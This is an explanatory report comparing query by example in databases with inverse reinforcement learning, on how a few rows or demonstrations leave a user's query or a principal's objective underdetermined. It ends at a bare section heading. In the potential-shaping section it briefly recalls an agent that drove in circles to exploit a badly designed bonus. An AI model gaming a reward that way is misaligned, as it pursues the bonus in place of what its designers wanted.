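# Inferring intent from a few examples: what query by example shows about learning a principal's objective from sparse demonstrations

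## What are query by example and learning an objective from demonstrations?

Query by example (QBE) is a way of searching a database in which the user gives a few rows of the wanted answer and the system infers the query behind them. *Example-driven semantic-similarity-aware query intent discovery* (Fariha, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) opens with a user who types two names, Dan Suciu and Sam Madden, into a database of computer scientists. The database has one table of academics and another of their research interests, and both of these people work on data management. A person would guess that the user wants data-management researchers, but a query for every academic in the table also returns both names. Earlier systems looked only at the form of the examples (two entries from the column of academics' names), so they would choose that broad query, as they would for any other names from the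 column.

Robots that learn from people face a similar problem. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) describe a robot arm that works around a table, a laptop and a person. Someone demonstrates one path for it. The demonstrator may want the robot to stay close to the person, avoid the laptop, or both, or may just like curved paths. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer the objective that produced recorded behaviour of this kind.

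In both cases, a system acts on behalf of a principal, the person or body whose objective it should pursue, and the principal has given it very little information about that objective.

### Two senses of query by example

A relational database keeps its data in tables, and most people query it in a language called SQL. Queries rely largely on three operations. Selection keeps the rows that meet a condition, such as a research interest in data management. Projection keeps some columns and drops the rest. A join links rows of different tables that share a value, such as an identity number that appears with a person's name in one table and with a research interest in another. Confusingly, SQL's keyword "select" performs projection, while the condition after "where" performs selection, as the textbook chapter *Notes on Practical Languages* explains. The broad query for the two names needs only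 a projection, while the narrow one needs all three operations.

To write the narrow query, a user has to know how someone else laid out the tables. *Example-driven User Intent Discovery* (Fariha, Cousins and colleagues, 2020) describes a film database in which one table holds titles and years, another holds genres, and a third connects the two. Even looking up a film's genre requires joining all three.

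The name "query by example" is older than the inference problem. Moshé Zloof devised the original system at IBM in the 1970s and presented it in *Query-by-Example* (1975) as a query language for non-programmers. The user fills in an empty template of a table. A textbook appendix, *Other Relational Query Languages*, illustrates this with a bank. To list the loans of the Perryridge branch, the user types "Perryridge" in the branch column of the loan template and "P.", for print, in the loan-number column. To get the names of the customers who hold those loans, the user opens a second template, for borrowers, puts "P." in the customer-name column, and types the same placeholder in the loan-number column of both templates. The placeholder, which is the "example" in the system's name, stands for any loan number, and using it in both templates joins the two tables.

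The entries in such a template fully specify the query. Zloof's later work treats filling in templates as a kind of programming. The abstract of *The system for business automation (SBA)*, which extends the language to forms and charts, uses the phrase "programming within two-dimensional skeleton tables". Microsoft Access later brought a graphical version to personal computers. In a short history of the field in *Generating Query Context for Relational Databases*, Jindal, Pandey and colleagues (2026) write that Zloof's system "infers the intended query", which mixes the old sense of query by example with the new one. The system has to find a condition when a user types "Dan Suciu, Sam Madden", whereas a user who types "Perryridge" has already stated one.

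Newer systems take rows of the answer and search for queries that would return them. Jindal and colleagues list one that looks for minimal queries that use only projections and joins and whose output includes the given rows. Another on their list shows the user further examples and narrows down the query step by step. The advantage is that someone who knows a few of the right answers doesn't need to know SQL or how the tables are laid out. In their 2020 paper, Fariha and colleagues had 35 students from a university database course search a film database, partly by writing SQL and partly with SQuID, a QBE system that picks the most probable query. The students got more accurate results with SQuID, in less time and with fewer attempts.

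Language models now write a good deal of SQL from questions in plain English, and examples can help with this too. Jindal and colleagues built a system that gives a model sample questions, each paired with the pieces of a query that answer it, to show how questions map onto a particular database. The user still states the request in words, so this is a different problem from inferring a request from two names.

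### Programs from examples

Programming by example (PBE) is the wider field, in which a system infers a program from a few input-output pairs. The best-known product is FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel. Suppose a user has a column of full names and types "Suciu" beside "Dan Suciu". A program that takes the last word of the name fits this example, and so does one that drops the first word. The two programs give the same result for every two-word name but different results for a three-word name.

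Fariha and colleagues treat QBE as a harder branch of PBE. In much of PBE, the user either supplies a small input with its complete output or demonstrates the procedure. A database user can do neither. The input is the whole database, which is fixed and usually large, and the user can name only a small part of the output. Far more queries therefore fit the examples than a PBE system typically has to handle.

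The two names are positive examples, items known to belong to the wanted set. A negative example would be an item known not to belong, such as an academic the user has explicitly ruled out. QBE users normally give only positive examples, and the academics they leave out might be unwanted or might not have come to mind.

Many computer scientists use "programming by demonstration" as another name for PBE, or treat the two together. *ValiAssist* (2026), which describes a tool for checking automated feedback to programming students, does the latter. Roboticists more often keep the phrase for teaching by action, where a person performs a task and the machine has to generalise from the performance. A row is a piece of the result the principal wants, whereas a demonstration is a course of action by someone trying to bring about a result, and the record may never show that result.

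### Objectives from demonstrations

IRL uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trying to collect reward. A state describes the situation at one moment. In the experiments of Hwang and colleagues, where the arm hands over a mug of coffee, the state is 19 numbers that record the position and rotation of the robot's gripper, the table, the laptop and the person. An action is what the robot does next. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. A reward function scores each state or, in some versions, each combination of state and action, and the best policy collects the highest total score over time.

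Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers a reward function under which a set of demonstrations makes sense, or a probability for each of many such functions. To do this, it needs some assumption about how competently the demonstrator pursues the objective, and usually a description of how actions change the state.

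Learning the demonstrator's objective, rather than copying the demonstrated path, can help a robot adapt when the scene changes. If someone moves the laptop to the other end of the table, a robot that replays the old path may carry the coffee straight over it, whereas a robot with a reward function that penalises closeness to the laptop can plan a new path. This works only if the robot has inferred the right function. If it learned "stay near the person" from the same demonstration, it has no reason to go round the laptop.

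Work on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is about a quarter of a century old. *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2013) uses the formalism from a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. In 2004, Pieter Abbeel and Ng applied the idea to apprenticeship learning, which aims to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour. In 2007, Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir recast IRL as a probability problem, which lets a system consider many reward functions at once. Their method needs a lot of computation because it has to sample extensively from the space of possible rewards.

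A reward function is only a formal stand-in for an objective. The person at the table presumably has no list of scores in mind, and might struggle to say how many centimetres from the laptop is far enough. This is also true of queries, to a lesser degree, since a user can want "researchers like these two" without having decided on an exact condition.

### Candidate sets and Bayes' rule

The candidate set is the set of all hypotheses that fit the evidence so far. Its members are queries in QBE, programs in PBE and reward functions in IRL. Researchers call it a version space in concept learning and a feasible set in reward learning. According to *Type-driven Neural Programming by Example* (2020), PBE systems traditionally eliminate hypotheses as examples contradict them and ask the user when several programs remain.

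Both fields report that the set of possible queries or objectives stays large when there is little evidence. Deutch and Gilad (2016), in *Query By Provenance*, observe that when users can give only a few examples, many inherently different queries may qualify. Hwang and colleagues call reward learning "fundamentally ill-posed", because many reward functions can explain the same demonstration. Their simplified simulation describes a path by five features, such as distance from the laptop or the tilt of the mug, and the simulated person may favour, dislike or ignore each one. Even this allows 242 possible preferences, excluding total indifference.

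Striking out hypotheses cannot settle the case of the two names, since both queries survive. Probability can go further. The prior is how plausible a hypothesis is before the evidence comes in. The likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. The posterior is how plausible the hypothesis is afterwards, and Bayes' rule connects the three:

posterior = prior × likelihood ÷ overall probability of the evidence

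The division only makes the posteriors add up to one, so the product of prior and likelihood is enough to compare two hypotheses. Fariha and colleagues apply the rule to their opening example, where the evidence is that both names belong to data-management researchers. In their small excerpt of the table, three of the seven academics work on data management. If the user wants all academics (the broad query) and picks two at random, the probability that both work on data management is 3/7 × 3/7, or about 0.18. If the user wants only data-management researchers (the narrow query), the probability is 1. If these are the only two candidates and they have equal priors, the narrow query has a posterior of 1 ÷ 1.18, or about 0.84, and the broad one has about 0.16.

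The two names shift the odds a long way toward the narrow query, but the result also depends on the prior odds and on how the user chose the names. If the broad query had started out six times as plausible as the narrow one, it would still be slightly ahead (6 × 0.18 is about 1.1). The figure of 0.18 assumes that the user picks names at random from the wanted set. The calculation would have to change for a user who lists the two most famous academics, or the two from the office next door.

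"Fitting the evidence" is a looser standard for demonstrations than for queries. A query either returns both names or it does not, but a person who wants the robot to avoid the laptop may still demonstrate a clumsy path that passes too close to it. A system that rejected every objective that didn't fit the demonstration perfectly could therefore discard the true one. Hwang and colleagues follow a common practice and model the demonstrator as noisily rational, meaning that better paths are more probable but worse ones remain possible. Each candidate objective is then weighted by how probable it makes the demonstrations, rather than simply kept or rejected. If every possible demonstration is equally probable under both of two reward functions, no number of demonstrations will change their relative probability from what the prior assigned.

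### Are the two problems alike?

Demonstrations are one of the main ways to convey to an AI system what its principal wants. The question is whether they are ambiguous in the same way as query examples, and whether the same remedies work. PBE has several remedies. *ValiAssist* notes that FlashFill ranks the programs that fit, while Wrangler, a data-cleaning tool, has the user resolve the ambiguity through previews and confirmations. A system can also make an assumption about how the user chose the examples, as the calculation above did. Reward learning has its own priors, models of the demonstrator and ways of asking for information.

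There is reason to expect a good match between the two problems, because both involve a few observations that many hypotheses could explain, and Bayes' rule applies to a reward function exactly as it does to a query. But two differences give reason for doubt. A database user who sees theorists and roboticists in the results where there should be none can try again, whereas people may discover that a reward function is wrong only when the robot acts on it in a situation nobody demonstrated. Demonstrations also mix what people want with what they are able to do, a problem that affects typed names much less.

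A search of recent preprints found no direct comparison of QBE with IRL, though one may exist. The closest work is *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), on robots that imitate from a handful of demonstrations. It represents the demonstrator's intent as a program and weighs each candidate program by its prior probability times the probability of the demonstrated motions given that program. This combines the kind of hypothesis used in PBE with the kind of evidence used in IRL, but it starts from robot motions rather than database rows. This report therefore draws on both literatures to compare queries with objectives.

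## What do a few positive examples leave open about a query?

A user who types "Dan Suciu, Sam Madden" leaves at least two queries open, and most examples leave many more. Fariha and colleagues also describe a search of a film database with three names from a public list of funny actors: Eddie Murphy, Jim Carrey and Robin Williams. In the database, all three are male and American and have appeared in more than 40 comedies. The user may or may not have intended each property as a condition, so 2³ = 8 queries return the three names. They range from a query with all three filters to one with none, which returns everyone in the database.

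### The narrowest and the broadest fit

In the early 1980s the computer scientist Tom Mitchell described candidate elimination, a method for tracking such a candidate set without listing its members. Dropping a condition from a query can only add rows to its answer, so any query between the most specific and the most general ones that fit the examples must also fit. The system therefore needs to store only the most specific and most general queries.

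Suppose the database also records each actor's decade of birth, so that a query can have up to four conditions. The specific boundary starts at a query that returns nobody, and the general boundary starts at the query that returns everybody.

1. The user types Eddie Murphy. The specific boundary widens just enough to include him, and becomes "male, American, more than 40 comedies, born in the 1960s". The general boundary already includes him and stays where it is.
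2. The user adds Jim Carrey, who was also born in the 1960s. Neither boundary moves.
3. The user adds Robin Williams, who was born in 1951. The specific boundary drops the decade of birth. The general boundary is still "everybody", and the eight queries from above lie between the two.
4. The user rules out Sylvester Stallone, an American man with far fewer comedies. Every query without the comedy condition returns him, so all of those go, and the general boundary narrows to "more than 40 comedies".

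Four queries are left. If the user rejects a British man and an American woman who each have more than 40 comedies, only the query with all three filters remains. If the user instead accepts both people, the most specific possible query becomes the same as the most general one, which has only the comedy condition.

Positive examples alone could not have done this. A positive example eliminates a query only if the query fails to return it. Positive examples therefore can't eliminate any query broader than the one the user wants, including the query with no conditions, which returns every row. If the user does want American men with more than 40 comedies, every name they add will match that description, so all eight queries may still fit after 30 names.

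Candidate elimination is also brittle. If the user rules out one person by mistake, the system may permanently discard the right query, and contradictory examples can leave it with no candidates. The method works only if the wanted query is among the candidates in the first place. The film database has no column for "funny", and the number of comedies only approximates it.

### How many hypotheses fit in practice

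The example has only eight possible queries because it allows only three yes-or-no choices. Twenty shared properties would give 2²⁰ queries, or about a million. Numerical conditions add more. Anyone with more than 40 comedies also has more than 39, more than 38 and so on down to zero, so if the threshold can vary, the comedy condition has 41 versions and the eight queries become 168.

The numbers for programs are far larger. *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* (Mayer, Soares and colleagues, 2015) mentions sets of the order of 10³⁰ programs that all fit the user's examples. No computer could list that many, but the programs share most of their parts, so a technique called version space algebra can store them compactly. Suppose a user wants to turn "Dan Suciu" into "Suciu, D." A program might get "Suciu" from the last word or the last five characters, and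 "D" from the first letter or the first capital. Any way of getting one piece works with any way of getting the other, so the system stores the options for each piece instead of every combination. If an output had ten pieces with 1,000 options each, 10,000 stored entries would represent 10³⁰ programs.

This makes it practical to rank the programs or ask the user about them, but it doesn't remove any. The program that takes the last five characters is still in the set, and it will turn "Sam Madden" into "adden, S."

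### What the missing rows mean

In the film search, negative examples narrowed the possible queries the most, but QBE users rarely give any. A system can infer them without asking the user by making a closed-world assumption, which treats every row the user did not list as unwanted. Under an open-world assumption, an unlisted row may or may not be wanted.

The closed-world assumption treats everyone the user doesn't name as a negative example. In the excerpt of seven academics, the user names two, so the other five become negative examples. This rules out the query for all academics. Unfortunately, it also rules out the query for data-management researchers, because there are three of them and the user named only two. Either no query is left, or only a contrived one that happens to return exactly those two people.

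The closed-world assumption is reasonable when someone has the whole answer but has lost the query, as with an old report that nobody remembers how to reproduce. Researchers call recovering the query "query reverse engineering". Fariha and colleagues compared their open-world system, SQuID, with TALOS, a leading closed-world system for this task, and found that SQuID's queries often had orders of magnitude fewer conditions. For a user with only a few names in mind, the open-world assumption is the only realistic one, but it doesn't rule out the broad queries.

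### Would endless positive examples be enough?

Would the problem go away with more than three names? E. Mark Gold studied an extreme version of this question in 1967, partly to understand how people learn to speak. He defined a language as a set of strings, so his results also apply to sets of rows.

*Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) describes the model. The learner knows which class of languages the target comes from. It receives an endless sequence of strings that includes every member of the target at least once, in any order, and nothing else. After each string it guesses a language, and nobody tells it whether the guess is right. It identifies the target in the limit if, from some point on, it keeps making the same correct guess. To identify a class, it must succeed for every language in the class and every order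 of presentation.

Gold proved that no learner can identify a class of languages from positive examples alone if the class contains every finite language and at least one infinite one. Even the regular languages, the sets of strings that simple search patterns can describe, form such a class.

Johnson (2004), in *Gold’s Theorem and Cognitive Science*, gives a short proof that needs only an endlessly growing chain of sets and their union. Take the sets {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, and the set of all positive whole numbers. An opponent repeats 1 until the learner guesses {1}, then presents 2 until the learner guesses {1, 2}, then introduces 3, and so on. If the learner guesses each finite set in turn, the opponent eventually presents every positive whole number, but the learner never settles on the set of all of them. If the learner instead settles on that infinite set at some stage, the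 opponent keeps presenting only numbers from the current finite set, and the learner is wrong about that set.

The difficulty comes from how the sets in the class relate to one another. Johnson points out that an infinite class in which no two sets share a member is trivial to learn, because a single example identifies the target. The proof also covers every learner, whatever biases its designers build in. Preferring some queries over others can therefore change which targets a system gets right, but it can't make the system right about every target in a class like this one.

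Adding negative examples lets a learner eventually identify the target. If the sequence contains every string, labeled as in or out of the target, the learner can go down a list of all the candidates and guess the first one that agrees with the labels so far. Each wrong candidate disagrees with the target about some string, so the label for that string will eventually rule it out. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, explain why the same procedure fails with only positive examples. If a larger set that contains the whole target comes earlier in the list, the learner stops there, because every example it sees also belongs to that set.

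### Tell-tale sets

In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which classes are learnable. The condition is that every language L in the class has a tell-tale, a finite set T of its members such that no language L′ in the class satisfies

T ⊆ L′ ⊊ L

Once the learner has seen all of T, the tell-tale for L, no smaller candidate inside L fits the examples. If every language has a tell-tale, the learner can guess the first candidate that contains all the examples and whose tell-tale has already appeared. If that guess is too narrow, a later example will fall outside it, and the tell-tale prevents the learner from settling on a guess that is too broad. A program also needs a procedure for listing the tell-tales, as Lange and colleagues explain.

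*A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari, 2025) uses a simple class without this property. The class contains the set of all integers and, for every integer i, the set of all integers except i. Any finite set of integers leaves out some i, so it also fits the set that lacks only i. The full set therefore has no tell-tale, and no learner can identify the class.

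The eight film queries have tell-tales if the database contains the right people. For "everybody", a single British woman with few comedies is enough, because she fails all three filters and so rules out the seven narrower queries. For the query with all three filters, any one example is enough, since no other candidate is narrower. A system that always guesses the narrowest query that fits the examples would eventually reach the right one, but it might never be able to confirm that its guess was right.

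Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that this uncertainty remains even with two candidates. If one is the set of all strings and the other is the set of even-length strings, a learner can guess "even" until an odd-length string appears, but however many even-length strings it has seen, it can't be sure the next one won't be odd. Identification in the limit guarantees only that the learner's guesses are eventually correct, which matters a great deal for QBE because the user stops after two or three names.

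Guessing the narrowest fit seems a sensible general policy, because a later positive example can contradict a guess that is too narrow but not one that is too broad. However, Lange and colleagues describe classes that are learnable only if the learner sometimes guesses too broadly and later withdraws that guess, even though it still fits every example seen so far.

Some classes become learnable when the learner can offer several guesses at once. Charikar and colleagues show that two guesses are enough if the target is the set of all integers with at most one missing. One guess is always the full set, and the other omits the first integer, in some fixed order, that has not yet appeared. If up to two integers may be missing, the learner needs three guesses. In general, k guesses suffice exactly when the class splits into k classes that are each learnable with one guess.

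Choosing examples at random doesn't help by itself. Charikar and colleagues also consider examples drawn independently from an unknown distribution over the target set. The probability of a wrong guess can fall exponentially with the number of examples if the class is learnable, but otherwise no learner can make it fall to zero for every target and every distribution. To learn more from random examples, a learner has to know something about how the user picks them.

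### Finding more members without knowing the set

A user who types the names of three funny actors may only want a fourth. Finding one is easier than identifying the query, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that the equivalent task is always possible in Gold's setting. For any countable list of infinite languages, some learner eventually produces only new strings that belong to the target language.

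One of their examples uses evenly spaced whole numbers. Some candidate sets have a smallest member, such as 4, 7, 10 and so on, while others continue without end in both directions. No learner can identify the target in this class, but a learner that has seen 4 and 10 can infer that 16, 22 and 28 are also members, because every candidate that contains 4 and 10 contains them too. Similarly, in the film search, any other American man with more than 40 comedies belongs to the answer under all eight queries, so a system can suggest him without choosing among the queries.

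In harder classes, the surviving candidates may have nothing in common beyond the examples. The general method goes down the list of candidates and keeps each one that fits the examples and lies inside every earlier candidate that also fits. The kept candidates form a chain, each contained in the one before. Eventually the target joins the chain for good, and every set after it is a subset of the target. The learner never finds out where in the chain the target is, but if it searches far enough down the list and takes its strings from the last set in the chain, they will belong to the target.

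The learner may sacrifice breadth, producing strings from a smaller and smaller part of the target. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) proves that, in general, no learner can converge to producing all the unseen members and nothing else. But Kleinberg and Wei later showed that a learner can cover a subset of positive density, so its share of the target does not shrink to nothing.

The number of examples needed can also be enormous. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, study how many examples are always enough for a given finite family of languages. That number can be large when several infinite languages have a large but finite overlap. For example, if two languages share exactly a million strings and a learner has seen only those, any new string it produces could be wrong. For regular languages, the required number can grow double-exponentially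 with the size of the family. For context-free languages, a broader class that covers things like matched brackets, no algorithm can compute a sufficient number even for a family of two.

These are worst cases, in which the examples may be as unhelpful as possible. *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (2026) reports that, for any finite family of regular languages, a helpful teacher needs to give only one example per target for a learner to produce new members that are certain to be correct. Identifying the target can take many more examples, even with a teacher. For every power of two from 2 upward, the paper constructs a family of that many languages in which identifying a target can take at least as many examples as there are other languages. In a family of 1,024, that is at least 1,023 examples, but a learner needs none to produce members that are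 certain to be correct, because all the languages have infinitely many members in common.

For QBE, this means "find me another one" is a much safer request than "find me all of them". Most database queries are of the second kind. Someone who wants a complete list of data-management researchers needs the system to decide correctly who belongs on it, including in borderline cases.

### Fitting queries to labelled examples

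Database theorists have studied the edges of the candidate set in detail for conjunctive queries, which join their conditions with "and" and can link several tables. *Extremal Fitting Problems for Conjunctive Queries* (ten Cate, Dalmau and colleagues, 2022) calls a query fitting if it returns every positive example and no negative one. As in Mitchell's method, any query that lies between two fitting queries also fits. There may be infinitely many different fitting queries.

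If any conjunctive query fits, there is a most specific one, and the system can build it by merging the positive examples. In one of the paper's examples, recast here as films, the first database has a film whose director also wrote it, and the second has a film whose writer also starred in it. In both, the director has won a prize. Merging pairs up the entries column by column and keeps only what holds in both databases. It drops the overlaps between jobs, because they differ, and keeps the prize, so the resulting query is "there is a film whose director has won a prize". The query "there is a film" also fits, but it is less specific.

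Merging n examples of m facts each can produce a query with as many as mⁿ conditions. Deciding whether any conjunctive query fits a set of labelled examples is coNExpTime-complete, so every algorithm for it needs exponential time in the worst case. Finding the most general fitting queries is harder still. There may be no finite set of them that covers every fitting query, and when there is one, it can be double-exponentially large.

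Finding a fitting query becomes easier when queries may also use "or". A system can then construct one in polynomial time, if one exists, by turning each positive example into a full description and joining the descriptions with "or". The resulting query fits the examples perfectly but generalises very little, since a new row has to match everything about one of the old ones. For conjunctive queries, *Extremal Fitting CQs do not Generalize* (2023) proves that a system that always returns the most specific fit cannot reliably predict new cases from a polynomial number of examples. The same holds for a system that always returns the most general fit.

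A finite set of labelled examples can sometimes rule out every query but one. In the film search, for example, each of the three people the user ruled out fails just one of the three filters, so any query that drops a filter returns at least one of them. More generally, ten Cate and colleagues use a frontier, which is a finite set of minimal weakenings of a query such that any broader query is at least as broad as one of them. One positive example that meets only the query's conditions, plus one negative example for each weakening, rules out every other query.

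Some queries have no frontier, and no finite set of examples can single them out. A query has no frontier when its conditions form a loop that doesn't pass through the column the user asked for, and the query can't be expressed more simply. For example, a user might search for academics who advised someone in a ring of three researchers, each of whom cites the next. Even when a frontier exists, the examples in the theory can each come with their own made-up database, but a QBE user can only point to rows in the existing one.

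### Same rows today, different rows tomorrow

Examples from a single database may not identify the query, however many rows the user provides. For ten Cate and colleagues, two queries are equivalent if they return the same rows on every possible database, but a user sees only what they return on the present one. Suppose that everyone in the film database with more than 40 comedies is American. The comedy query then returns the same people with or without the nationality filter. Even if the user listed the complete answer and labeled every other person in the database as unwanted, both queries would still fit.

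This makes no difference for a single search, since the user gets the right people either way. It matters if someone saves the query and runs it again, for instance to update a mailing list every month. If a British actor with 41 comedies is added to the database, only one of the queries will return that actor. To find out in advance which query the user meant, the system would have to ask about a person who isn't in the database, or describe the condition in words and ask the user about it.

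## Do demonstrations leave the same things open about an objective?

A demonstration narrows down an objective in much the same way as an example row narrows down a query. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define the feasible set of a demonstrated policy as all the reward functions under which that policy is optimal. If J stands for the total reward that a policy can expect to collect, a reward function r is feasible when

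J(demonstrated policy, r) = J(best policy, r)

A second demonstration has its own feasible set, and only the reward functions in both sets remain candidates. Likewise, a query remains a candidate after two example rows only if it returns both.

### A case with 26 candidates

When the robot arm carries coffee past a laptop to a person, three features describe its path: how far it stays from the laptop, how close it keeps to the person and how level it holds the mug. The objective gives each feature a weight of −1, 0 or +1, for dislike, indifference or liking. A path's reward is the weighted sum of its features. There are 3³ = 27 such objectives, or 26 without the one that gives every feature a weight of 0.

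Suppose the arm has only two possible paths, and the demonstrator picks the one that scores one unit higher on distance from the laptop, one unit higher on closeness to the person, and the same on the mug. The difference between the paths is (+1, +1, 0), so the choice is optimal if the first two weights add up to zero or more. Six of the nine combinations of those weights meet this condition, and the third weight can take any of its three values. That gives 18 candidates, or 17 without the all-zero objective. If the demonstrator would pick this path only if it were strictly better, the first two weights must add up to more than zero, and nine candidates remain.

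In a second scene, the demonstrator gives up one unit of closeness to the person for one more unit of distance from the laptop, a difference of (+1, −1, 0). The first weight must now be at least as large as the second. This leaves 11 candidates if ties are allowed and three if they are not: (+1, 0, −1), (+1, 0, 0) and (+1, 0, +1). All three put positive weight on distance from the laptop and zero weight on closeness to the person. A finer scale of weights would leave more candidates, since a first weight of +1 and a second of +0.5 also fit both choices.

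The third weight could still be anything, because the mug was equally level on both paths in both scenes. More demonstrations of this kind wouldn't change that. Similarly, when everyone in the film database with more than 40 comedies was American, no choice of rows could show whether the user cared about nationality.

### What the demonstrator did not do

The example also shows an advantage of demonstrations over positive rows. Positive rows cannot eliminate any query broader than the one the user wants, but here two demonstrations cut 26 candidates to three without any explicit negative evidence. This is possible because every demonstration includes a comparison between the path taken and the one not taken.

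*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) restates a theorem by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell that a policy is optimal if and only if, in every state, the chosen action is worth at least as much as any other action, counting later reward. With 100 states and four actions, a complete demonstrated policy therefore gives 300 inequalities. Each is linear in the rewards, so the rewards that satisfy them all form a solid with flat faces, and each new inequality can cut off a piece. A single recorded path gives less information because it shows the person's choices only in the states along the way.

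If the demonstrator may choose freely among equally good actions, no demonstration can rule out a reward function that is zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal under it. This reward function is the counterpart of the query with no conditions, which only a negative example can rule out. To rule out the zero reward, a system has to assume that the demonstrator sometimes takes every action that is tied for best, so that an action the demonstrator never takes must be worse. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) make this assumption for optimal demonstrators in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They concede that it may be demanding, but argue that getting it wrong does little harm if the aim is to find a good policy, since the learned reward still won't make a bad action optimal.

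This resembles the closed-world assumption in QBE, which treats every unlisted row as unwanted. It is easier to defend for demonstrations because an arm that goes round the laptop can't also go over it, whereas a user who types "Dan Suciu" could have typed 50 other names as well. But demonstrators can reject only the alternatives they know about, so someone who never noticed a shorter path between the laptop and the wall has not rejected it.

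### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

Some differences between reward functions don't affect behaviour. If a reward function depends only on the state, multiplying it by a positive number or adding the same constant to every state's reward changes no decision in any environment. Amin and Singh give the example of four states worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, which could equally well be worth 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They compare this to measuring money in dollars or cents. Similarly, a user can write an SQL query in several ways that return the same rows from every database.

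Potential shaping is a less obvious change. It involves a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that says how much a reward counts if it arrives one step later. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For example, let γ be 0.9, and suppose the arm can reach the person in two steps, either over the laptop or around it. The route over the laptop has a reward of −5 on the first step and 0 on the second. The detour has rewards of −1 and 0, so it is better, with a total of −1 against −5. Now give the position above the laptop a potential of 10 and all other positions a potential of 0. The reward for moving to that position changes from −5 to −5 + 0.9 × 10 = 4, and the reward for leaving it changes from 0 to −10. The route over the laptop still totals 4 + 0.9 × (−10) = −5.

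The arm loses on the way out what it gained on the way in, so the new function doesn't show that the person likes having coffee above the laptop, though reading it step by step might suggest that. On any endless path, the added terms cancel except for −Φ at the starting state, which is the same for every path from there. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential shaping always preserves the optimal policy, and that no other kind of added reward can guarantee this without further assumptions about the environment. This helped engineers who wanted to add bonuses to make a system learn faster. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recalls an agent that drove in circles because of a badly designed bonus. With potential shaping, it would have gained no advantage from doing so.

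For someone trying to infer the reward, the same result is bad news. The problem is older than IRL: the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 whether optimal behaviour is enough to recover the costs behind it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give an exact answer for demonstrators who are "soft-optimal". Such a demonstrator takes each action a in state s with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ), where Q is the action's total value, including later rewards, and λ sets how random the choices are. Cao and colleagues prove that, for any such policy π and any assignment of values v to the states, exactly one reward function produces both:

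reward(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the next states)

Behaviour determines the first term, but v can be anything. For example, with 100 states and four actions, there are 400 rewards to find. The demonstrator's four action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so they supply only 300 independent numbers. The other 100 unknowns are the values of v, one per state.

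Kang (2026) states in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that two reward functions lead to the same soft-optimal policy if and only if they differ by a potential-based shaping term. Econometricians proved this in 2002 for models of how workers or firms make a series of choices, and Kang shows that these models are mathematically the same as this kind of IRL. The result holds because choices show how much better one action is than another in the same state, but not how much of the advantage comes immediately and how much comes later. In the coffee example with λ = 1, the demonstrator takes the detour about 55 times for each time they go over the laptop. An observer can infer from this that the detour is better by 4, but not whether the laptop route has rewards of −5 and 0 or of +4 and −10.

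A perfect demonstrator would reveal even less. They would take the detour every time, whether it was better by 4 or by 0.04. Skalse and colleagues show that a policy that takes all and only the best actions determines the reward only up to changes that keep the same actions best. A soft-optimal demonstrator's occasional mistakes carry information about how much better one action is than another, if the observer knows how the demonstrator makes mistakes.

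### Rewards that agree in one environment and part in another

Cao and colleagues relate the problem to the economist Robert Lucas's argument that a rule describing how people behave under one government policy may fail under another, because people adapt. To predict what they will do, we need to know what they want. This is also a main reason for a robot to learn a reward function rather than copy a path, so it matters whether the reward functions in a feasible set still lead to the same behavior when conditions change.

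They may not. The two reward functions from the coffee example lead to different routes in a robot with a discount factor of 0.4 instead of 0.9. Under the original function, the route over the laptop still totals −5 and the detour −1. Under the shaped function, the potential no longer cancels, because it did so only at the old discount factor. The laptop route now totals 4 − 0.4 × 10 = 0, so the robot carries the coffee over the laptop.

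A change in the outcomes of actions can have the same effect. Suppose a robot puts a mug down on an uneven table, where the mug slides half the time. One reward function gives 2 whether the mug stays or slides. Another gives 10 if it stays and −6 if it slides, which also averages 2. If handing the mug to the person is worth 5 under both functions, then handing it over is the better choice under both, and no demonstration at this table can distinguish them. On a more even table, where the mug stays nine times out of ten, putting it down is still worth 2 under the first function but averages 8.4 under the second, so a robot that learned the second function would now put the mug down.

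Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any true reward function and any two environments, another reward function can have the same averages as the true one in the first environment and give any scores at all in the second to actions whose outcome probabilities have changed. Demonstrations from the first environment therefore can't guarantee that a learner will score those actions correctly in the second.

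The theorem holds only if the reward can depend on the state that an action happens to lead to. If the reward can depend only on the current state and the action, the mug example is impossible, because putting the mug down gets the same score whether or not the mug slides. Potential shaping usually remains possible in some form under this restriction. But the restriction is an assumption about what the person cares about, and many people care whether the mug slides.

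This problem was milder for saved queries. Two queries that give different results for a newly added actor still give the same results for every row that was already in the database, and the user can read both conditions. But a change of environment can reverse a robot's choice even in a situation the person has already demonstrated.

### Several environments

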